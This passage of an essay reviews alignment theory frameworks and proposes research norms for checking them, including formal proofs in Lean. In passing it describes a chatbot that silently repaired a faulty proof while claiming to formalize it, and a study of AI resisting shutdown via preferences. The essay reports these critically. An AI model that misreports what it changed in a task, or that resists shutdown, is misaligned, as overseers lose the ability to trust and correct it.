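John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is much easier to state. The idea is that many different minds, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, an AI system should contain something that corresponds to human concepts, and people would have a better chance of getting it to pursue what they want.

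Wentworth's main example is a turning gear. Anyone can work out its speed of rotation from any small patch, but the far side of the gear carries no information about the motion of a single atom. He proposed that natural abstractions are made of information stored redundantly, like the gear's speed. He developed the idea over several years in a long series of posts that mixed intuitions, conjectures and proof sketches, so readers had trouble telling them apart.

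In 2023 Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan sorted this out in *Natural Abstractions*, a review that Wentworth helped with. They split the hypothesis into nine claims, wrote full proofs of two theorems and listed what was missing. Some of the main points were:

| Claim | Support in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Many minds learn similar abstractions | No theorem; mixed evidence from neural networks |
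| Abstractions are distinct and don't blend into each other | No theorem |
| Along a chain of variables, the information still useful for predicting distant ones settles into a stable summary | Proved, for infinitely long chains |
| That summary consists of redundant information | Proof sketch |
| The summary is small | No theorem |
| Given the abstractions, the details follow a simple family of distributions | Proof failed; Wentworth thought the claim 80% likely to be false |

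The limit of infinite distance is a problem because people care about things that matter only nearby, such as the speed of a gear.

Jenner and colleagues also pointed out that the amount of redundant information depends on how one describes a system. Suppose the positions of two particles follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. Each position then carries 0.51 nats of information about the other. Physicists also describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. These two quantities are independent, so the redundancy is zero.

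Wentworth accepted most of the criticism and admitted he had been overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven. On the choice of variables, he replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favors dividing the world into nearby patches. The reviewers were not convinced, because it is also reasonable to track a centre of mass. They had also complained that vagueness puts the whole burden on critics, who have to refute every possible reading of a vague claim, whereas one counterexample is enough to refute a precise one. Critics of the free energy principle have had the same problem. Wentworth defended his informal style by arguing that making the wrong definition precise wastes effort. One reviewer sympathized but still thought more precision would lead to useful, true results sooner.

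*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a more precise version. The parts of a system must be independent once the value of a natural latent is known, which is the same condition that defines a Markov blanket, and each part alone must be enough to work out that value. The gear's speed roughly meets both conditions for two distant patches. The paper shows that two agents who make the same predictions are guaranteed to be able to translate a concept between their models if, and only if, it meets these conditions. The guarantee holds only in principle, since the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The result also doesn't establish whether real minds use natural latents. The 2024 post *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis, on grounds similar to an earlier argument that abstractions depend on the observer.

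One of the 2023 reviewers later stood by the criticisms but doubted that the review had been very useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then, even though nobody had refuted the hypothesis. The reviewer suggested that discussion had declined because Wentworth was writing less about the topic and no longer mentoring in a training programme, and because other research had become more exciting.

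### Singular learning theory

The mathematics of singular learning theory existed long before anyone applied it to alignment. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in which different parameters can produce the same function. In y = abx, for example, a = 2 and b = 3 give the same line as a = 1 and b = 6. Neural networks have a vast number of these overlaps, so they violate the assumptions of textbook statistics.

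Watanabe's central formula, in simplified form, is

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of observations, L is the average loss at the best point in some region of parameter space, and F is the surprisal of the whole data set if the parameters lie in that region. Statisticians call F a free energy too. The learning coefficient λ is lower where parameters can change a lot with little effect on the loss. A Bayesian learner favors the region with the lowest F. Suppose one region has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and another has L = 0.11 and λ = 1. The learner favors the second region, despite its higher loss, until it has about 3,200 observations, then switches to the first. The theory predicts that learning can happen in sudden stages.

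Liam Carroll made singular learning theory accessible to alignment researchers in an online series in 2023. That June, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting that started with a week of live-streamed tutorials. The mathematician Daniel Murfet set out the research programme in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

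Joar Skalse attended the June meeting and came away skeptical. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which Skalse posted about half a year later, disputes that the theory explains generalization, the ability of neural networks to do well on data they weren't trained on. It doesn't dispute Watanabe's theorems. For example, suppose one model of straight lines stores the slope as the cube of a parameter, and another stores the intercept as a cube. Both models can produce every line, but because a cube barely changes near zero, the first favors flat lines (λ = 2/3, against 1 for the rest) and the second favors lines through the origin. The theory correctly identifies which lines each model favors, but whether that preference leads to good predictions depends on the true relationship in the data.

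Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that explanations of the theory could begin with the gap between what people want from it and what it currently covers. He also thought Skalse's own suggestions could count as part of the same field. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the further objection that the formula is exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With realistic amounts of data and very many parameters, the error could be enormous.

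In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Carroll, Murfet and others estimated λ repeatedly while training small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. The estimates revealed separate stages, in which a small language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This is good evidence that λ tracks something real about how networks develop, and work on natural abstractions had lacked this kind of experiment. But it doesn't answer Skalse's objection, because a measurement can track learning without explaining why the trained network works on new data.

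*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk by Hoogland (2025), presents uses of singular learning theory in interpreting and aligning AI systems. A published summary of the talk still describes the theory as explaining why neural networks generalize. Newcomers who read only the summary will not know that anyone disputes this claim.

### Coherence arguments

Many alignment researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, because any other agent would end up with less than it could have had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, is the best-known advocate of this argument. For example, suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what they have for something they prefer. If they start with A, a trader can swap it for C, then B, then A again, leaving them with what they had at the start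 and three cents poorer.

This argument is short and easy to follow, but the theorems that are supposed to make it general are harder. Elliott Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that for about fifteen years people claimed such theorems exist but were vague about which ones they meant. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows what they claimed. The results they usually had in mind, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, *assume* several axioms about preferences and show that an agent who satisfies them can be described as maximizing expected utility. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

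An agent can violate the completeness axiom without losing out. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, and a €100 bonus for Rome might not change this. They might then give up Rome with the bonus for Paris, and later give up Paris for Rome without the bonus, which leaves them €100 worse off. They can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. This rule prevents anyone from exploiting them, even though their preferences stay incomplete.

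Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any of the many results showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour will have some matching regularity. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* discussion page also lists a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell with a theorem for a toy setting. These replies support the broader use of the term and a family of weaker results, but they don't provide the general theorem that people had been citing, so anyone who wants the strong conclusion still needs a separate argument for completeness.

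Shah had made a different objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. Calling an agent a utility maximizer therefore rules out no behaviour unless there are limits on what the utility function may depend on. The free energy principle similarly fits both the working and the broken thermostat.

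Thornley has since based a proposal on this gap. An AI system with suitably incomplete preferences might have no preference about when people shut it down, and so no reason to resist. In 2024 Thornley and others began training small agents to behave this way. This tests whether such preferences are workable more directly than arguing about what counts as a theorem.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

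Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which did much of the early mathematical work on alignment. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, commissioned an unusually thorough outside review to help it decide whether to fund MIRI. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight academics assessed how much progress a selection of MIRI's recent papers had made and how much the research agenda might reduce the risks from advanced AI.

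Open Philanthropy judged the MIRI work it had reviewed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. MIRI strongly disagreed. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement.

Soon afterwards MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher reviewed the paper very favorably, and Open Philanthropy cited this review in 2017 when it gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

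The reviewers and MIRI disagreed mostly about whether the results mattered. The papers had definitions and theorems like any others in mathematics, and the reviewers' main complaint was not that they were hard to follow. An outside mathematician is well placed to judge whether a theorem is correct and difficult, but has no special ability to judge whether it will help with machines that don't exist yet. Open Philanthropy's change of mind also rested largely on one reader, though one who had assessed the mathematics directly.

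### The free energy principle in alignment

Some alignment researchers have borrowed parts of the free energy principle. In 2022 Andrew Critch used Markov blankets to define "boundaries". He divides the world into the same four parts as Friston, and measures how much information leaks between the inside and the outside without passing through the boundary. An AI system that altered the walker's brain directly, instead of by making a noise the walker could hear, would violate the walker's boundary. David Dalrymple has proposed including such boundaries in formal safety requirements for AI systems, in a plan that also draws on infra-Bayesianism.

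Critch doesn't need the disputed claim that everything with a blanket infers its surroundings. He treats a boundary as something that can be more or less intact and that others ought to respect. But his approach still depends on the choice of variables. Bruineberg and colleagues found that adding a tendon to a diagram moved the patient's blanket, and the same change would alter what a safety rule based on blankets protects. A rule against bypassing the senses would also permit a persuasive lie, since the lie reaches its victim through the ears.

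Other proposals start from active inference, which some people present as a foundation for safe AI. In late 2022 Friston and several co-authors outlined a network of AI systems that would share beliefs with each other and with people. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* recommends active inference for clearing up confusion about agency. The framework treats a goal as a belief about the future, a definition that applies as easily to a language model as to a robot. But the reply also calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. The reply's author thinks most minds can't do this, but still expects the framework to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

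### Small audiences

The alignment frameworks are less like the earlier cases than their reputation for difficulty suggests. The 2020 posts on infra-Bayesianism come closest to being opaque. Specialists can check Watanabe's theorems, and the claims about natural abstractions were hard to evaluate mainly because they were vague.

Wentworth and Kosoy have also responded to critics differently from Mochizuki. Wentworth told his reviewers which of his proofs had failed, and they published that information. Kosoy mentored Matolcsi, answered Matolcsi's criticism and wished for more results herself. In both cases the critics had access to the author and still disagreed in public.

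Reputation still has some influence. One reason for the 2023 review of natural abstractions was that junior researchers seemed to overestimate the work's progress. But these audiences are tiny compared with Friston's, and a small audience can leave proofs unwritten or unchecked. Wentworth once wrote that he would ignore certain subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up. No one wrote out full proofs of his two main theorems for about a year and a half. In LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism, the 2020 introduction has 62 comments, while the eleven posts that contain only proofs have none. People may have read those proofs without commenting, but there is no public sign that anyone outside the project checked them.

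## Research norms for alignment theory

Unchecked theory is becoming more common because AI systems can now write it faster than anyone can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and each result took its models about three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) calls much of what such models write "math slop", which may be correct and even original but is miserable to read. Anyone could use the same tools to produce an alignment framework, with its own vocabulary and theorems, in an afternoon. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth expects that people's ability to tell slop from progress will be the main bottleneck if AI does more of the research.

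Better research norms could make this work easier to check, though most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

### A dated list of definitions and claims

The simplest norm is for a framework's authors to keep a public list of its definitions and main claims. Each entry would have a date, a status such as "proved", "conjectured" or "withdrawn", and a note of what it replaced. Readers would be less likely to learn different versions of a theory without knowing it, and critics would be less likely to refute a version that its authors have dropped. For the free energy principle, one entry could record that blankets over paths replaced blankets over states in 2022 and list the earlier results that don't carry over.

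The tools programmers use to store code automatically record changes. A few researchers keep similar records for prose. The web page for Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay on badly explained research, links to every change since publication. Proponents of integrated information theory number its major versions. In alignment, Kosoy and Appel keep a partial record by flagging their obsolete notation.

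The best evidence on dated records comes from medicine, where researchers have to register what a clinical trial will measure before it starts. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in leading journals with their registrations or protocols. They reported in 2019 that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter to the journal, and the journals published 23 of the letters. So a dated record doesn't prevent silent changes, but it lets outsiders detect them if they compare the record with the published report.

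Keeping a list like this takes its authors a few hours a year and causes them some embarrassment. Outsiders can now draft one without the authors' help by having a language model compare a decade of papers. But only the authors know whether a changed definition was a correction, a slip or a new theory.

### A worked example with code

Under this norm, researchers publish each new formalism with a small, fully worked numerical example and code to reproduce it. The reader who tried to apply Friston's papers to a slot-machine problem was looking for such an example. Infra-Bayesianism had no working agent for about six years, until Aryal and colleagues built one.

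Worked examples help people learn. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied solved algebra problems later solved similar ones faster than students who had spent the time attempting problems themselves. Whether examples also expose errors depends on who chooses them. Wentworth's example of a gear illustrates natural abstractions well, but his reviewers needed a different example, with two particles, to expose a weakness. Authors should therefore add a second example in which their framework disagrees with the standard method or fails, as Aryal and colleagues did with their rare traps.

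Some theories can't fully meet the norm. The algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to run, so an example has to be simple enough to work out by hand.

AI systems can write the code in minutes, which makes working code weaker evidence that the author understands the theory. But readers can also use these systems to easily test a written definition, by asking several models to turn it into a program without showing them the author's code. If the programs give different results on a small case, either a model has made a mistake or the definition is ambiguous, and readers can check a case that small by hand.

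### Rewriting by outsiders

Olah and Carter compare badly explained research to a debt, which people can reduce through distillation, the work of explaining it clearly. An author only has to write a good explanation once, and it saves time for every reader. If a clear rewrite takes 80 hours and saves each reader 10, it has saved as much time as it took after eight readers. Almost nobody had fully understood the original infra-Bayesian posts by early 2023, so anyone who counted existing readers would have decided against rewriting them, but that count would have left out the people who gave up.

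Wentworth called in 2022 for people to specialize in distilling alignment research. He had needed about two months to write up one result after working out the rough mathematics, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. Contests and training programmes took up the idea, but some of its supporters were disappointed with many of the resulting posts. Newcomers had often written these posts to learn, and the posts helped the writers more than the readers. Olah and Carter had already argued that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so researchers can't hand the job to beginners.

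Skilled explainers have had little reward. Distill, the online journal that published Olah and Carter's essay, stopped publishing in July 2021 and gave burnout among its volunteers as one reason (Distill, 2021). The mathematician Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and thought he would probably not have had the chance without a Fields Medal. Sanderson (2026) tells this story in *If math is more than proof* to argue that good explanations deserve the same kind of academic credit as proofs.

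The rewriter also has to be free to conclude that the argument fails. Wentworth described two kinds of distiller, one who works independently and one who works alongside a particular researcher. Working with the researcher gives access to reasoning that nobody has written down, but people whose jobs depend on a researcher may hesitate to report that a proof is broken. Wentworth helped with the 2023 review of natural abstractions, and it still reported that one of his proofs had failed. This is the best evidence for the norm in alignment, but it is only one case.

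An AI system can rewrite a paper for almost nothing, but it may repair the argument without saying so. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only the Lean version would assume the original argument was sound. Anyone who rewrites a theory, with or without AI, should list each step they changed.

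### Paid criticism

Critiquing a hard paper can take weeks and is usually unpaid. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. In one draft of the scheme, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper earns $600 if it arrives within three weeks. An excellent review that arrives within two weeks earns $1,500 if the reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract", a public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses that appears beside the original abstract. The organizers consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

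They tried a cheaper version, at about $850 a paper, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory. In one of the reviewer abstracts, Daniel Herrmann warns readers of a paper on decision theory that the formalism is dense, the theorems need strong assumptions and the proofs may seem anticlimactic. He also explains who would still benefit from reading the paper, which newcomers can rarely work out alone. The first reports came in promptly, but later replies were slow. Reviewers and authors seldom clashed over the abstracts.

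ODYSSEY had no unpaid group for comparison. In a controlled experiment published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor studied 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. A $100 reward for meeting a deadline made referees faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their reports, so paying referees may do more to speed up reviews than to improve them.

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It wants more counterexamples, refutations of published results and accounts of failed formalizations, which would give critics of a framework somewhere to publish. Kosoy and Murfet are among its eight senior editors. They are well qualified to find reviewers for work on infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory, but another editor should handle papers that criticize those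 frameworks.

One of the planned rules works against readers by letting authors withdraw their paper if they can't accept the reviewer abstract. The journal then publishes nothing, and the preprint it requires stays online without the reviewers' criticism unless a reviewer posts it separately.

Criticism also has to reach people who read the original, and the fisheries study suggests that it often doesn't. LessWrong lists the posts that link to a given post, but the list doesn't show which ones refute it and which only mention it. An editor could add a link to the criticism at the top of the original at almost no cost, though nobody seems to have tested whether readers would follow it.

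Prizes are another way to pay people, but they favour those who can afford to work without a guarantee of payment. One reader checked the 16 awards of an early alignment prize and found no winner with a full-time job in another field.

AI services already produce review reports for $30 to $50 a paper in about half an hour. At that price every theory paper could have one, but authors could also face hundreds of objections that take longer to answer than to generate. Funders could limit this by paying only for objections that the author concedes or an independent expert confirms.

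### Observations that would count against a framework

Proponents of a framework can also say in advance what result would make them give up a claim or trust it less. This addresses the problem of theories that fit any outcome, as the general free energy principle fits both thermostats. The Cogitate teams agreed on such results for two theories of consciousness. The Alignment Journal has a weaker requirement, that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong".

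Many claims in alignment concern future AI systems, so their proponents have to name something people could observe sooner. Proponents of natural abstractions could test whether networks with different designs learn the same concepts from the same data. A proponent of singular learning theory could use λ to predict which of two networks will do better on new data, then test both. The result would bear directly on Skalse's objection, which the experiments on stages of training did not settle.

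Theorists can agree on what counts as a failure, even though no observation can refute a theorem. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. A proposal failed if anybody could describe a plausible system that would do well in training and still mislead people. The Center had already published such counterexamples to its own ideas. Outsiders could see why an idea had failed without learning a large theory. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, although none solved the problem.

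Proponents can easily comply by naming a result they know won't occur, and they can blame the measurements afterwards, as some did after Cogitate. The norm is most useful when a rival theory predicts something different. AI systems make small training experiments quicker to run, but they also make it easy to revise a framework to fit whatever came out, so the date on the original prediction matters more than it used to.

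### Computer-checked proofs

Until recently, formalization took far too much work for a field as small as alignment. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Ordinary papers are cheaper to formalize. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 formalized papers, mostly on topics such as auctions and voting. Each took about a week's use of a $200-a-month AI subscription, or roughly $50. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that ten hours of classes were enough preparation for checking that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly.

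Formalization can also make a proof clearer. Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his proofs. Johan Commelin's team checked the proof by formalizing it, making only minor corrections, and simplified it without fully understanding it (Lean, 2026, slides).

If Friston had tried to formalize the 2013 lemma, Lean would have rejected the step from a zero slope to an exact Bayesian belief, years before Biehl and colleagues found the mistake. But Lean would accept the later version, in which the belief equals the posterior by definition. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but it doesn't check whether "belief" is a good name for the quantity it is attached to. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) similarly warns mathematicians that a formal statement may not mean what they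 think it means.

Several recent examples show how much the prose and the code can differ. The first is a deliberate mistake from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

| What the prose says | What the Lean code has |
| --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
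| Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960 | A corollary in the same paper, not the full conjecture |
| A bound in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper that needs four extra derivatives | A weaker bound that needs five |
| A proof that reward models learned from data have rational preferences | The same claim, entered as an axiom |

By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In the Navier–Stokes case, the final theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the code doesn't show the written proof is correct, not that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and people can still check a particular paper.

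The last row comes from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which formalizes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and applies it to alignment. According to the text, the paper provides machine-checked proofs about reward models, which use people's choices to learn what they want. But the printed code states the central claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The code also has a condition meant to require that the data cover enough of people's preferences, but any list with at least one entry satisfies it.

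The axiom as printed is also false. The code allows a reward model whose preferences match the data but leave every other pair of options unranked, and such preferences aren't rational in the required sense. One false axiom is enough for Lean to accept a proof of anything. If the code forced the preferences to follow from the utility function, the axiom would be true for any data, since any two numbers can be ranked. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so readers who check can catch this kind of problem in seconds.

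Garg thinks errors are most common when statements are translated into Lean, and so puts each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file that people can check without reading the proofs. A separate report lists where the Lean proof departs from the paper. Alignment theorists could adopt both practices. Even the short file may be hard to check, because a theorem is only as trustworthy as the definitions it depends on. In one AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry that formalizing everything in a hurry will do lasting damage.

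Readers who don't inspect the code still rely on other people. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts post, calls belief in a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority". A Lean check is a better authority than a famous author because anyone can, in principle, rerun it. But Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

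Now that AI makes formal proofs easy to produce, readers can reasonably ask for one whenever an alignment theorist claims an important theorem. But a proof no longer shows that the author worked hard or cared about the question. AI can prove thousands of theorems about definitions that fit no real system, so someone still has to judge whether the theorems matter, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did with MIRI's papers.

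### The case for early vagueness

All these norms could do harm if people apply them too soon. Olah and Carter think it is natural for young ideas to go through a stage of debt, and Cohn says that human mathematics often has a slop stage too. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had rigorous definitions of its basic terms, and physics would have suffered badly if they had waited for them. Wentworth defended his informal posts on similar grounds.

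The history of calculus makes vague ideas look more promising than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. Calculus also gave correct answers from the start, which most alignment frameworks can't yet do. Still, some important questions may have no settled concepts. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked whether the Alignment Journal would take very speculative philosophy, and admitted that reviewers would find it hard to judge. The journal now turns away agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. This policy is reasonable for a journal, as long as forums still welcome such essays.

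Vagueness does the most harm when readers don't notice it. Readers aren't misled when a post labels its main claim as a guess, but junior researchers overestimated natural abstractions partly because conjectures and theorems looked alike. Authors could label their claims from the start and leave the more demanding norms until they claim a proof or other people begin to build on the work or fund it. However, AI makes theory easier to produce, which makes it harder for readers to be patient with vague frameworks. Readers who can't give every framework the benefit of the doubt will probably reserve it for authors they have heard of, which will most hurt unknown authors with good early ideas.

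Demands for clarity can also favour established methods. Four of the papers in Garg's library remain unfinished because they need mathematics that no suitable Lean library yet covers. A theorist who uses standard probability can import most definitions, while one who invents a new kind of agent has to write and defend each definition. Journals should therefore count a formal proof in a paper's favour but not require one.

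Explaining also takes time from research, which matters a lot if there are few theorists and advanced AI is close. Olah and Carter reply that explaining an idea often improves it, but nobody seems to have measured how often. Until someone does, it makes sense to ask the originator only for things that take little time, such as a list of claims and one example, and to pay other people to do the rewriting.

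Critics may attack a simplified version of the theory, as Mochizuki says Scholze and Stix did. It is fairer to ask critics to write out their simplified version in full, and authors to name the first step at which the simplification changes the result. Requiring authors to approve the simplification instead would let them veto the criticism. Naming a step gives the critic something definite to answer. If the author can't name one, readers have good reason to take the criticism seriously, even if they can't follow the original theory.
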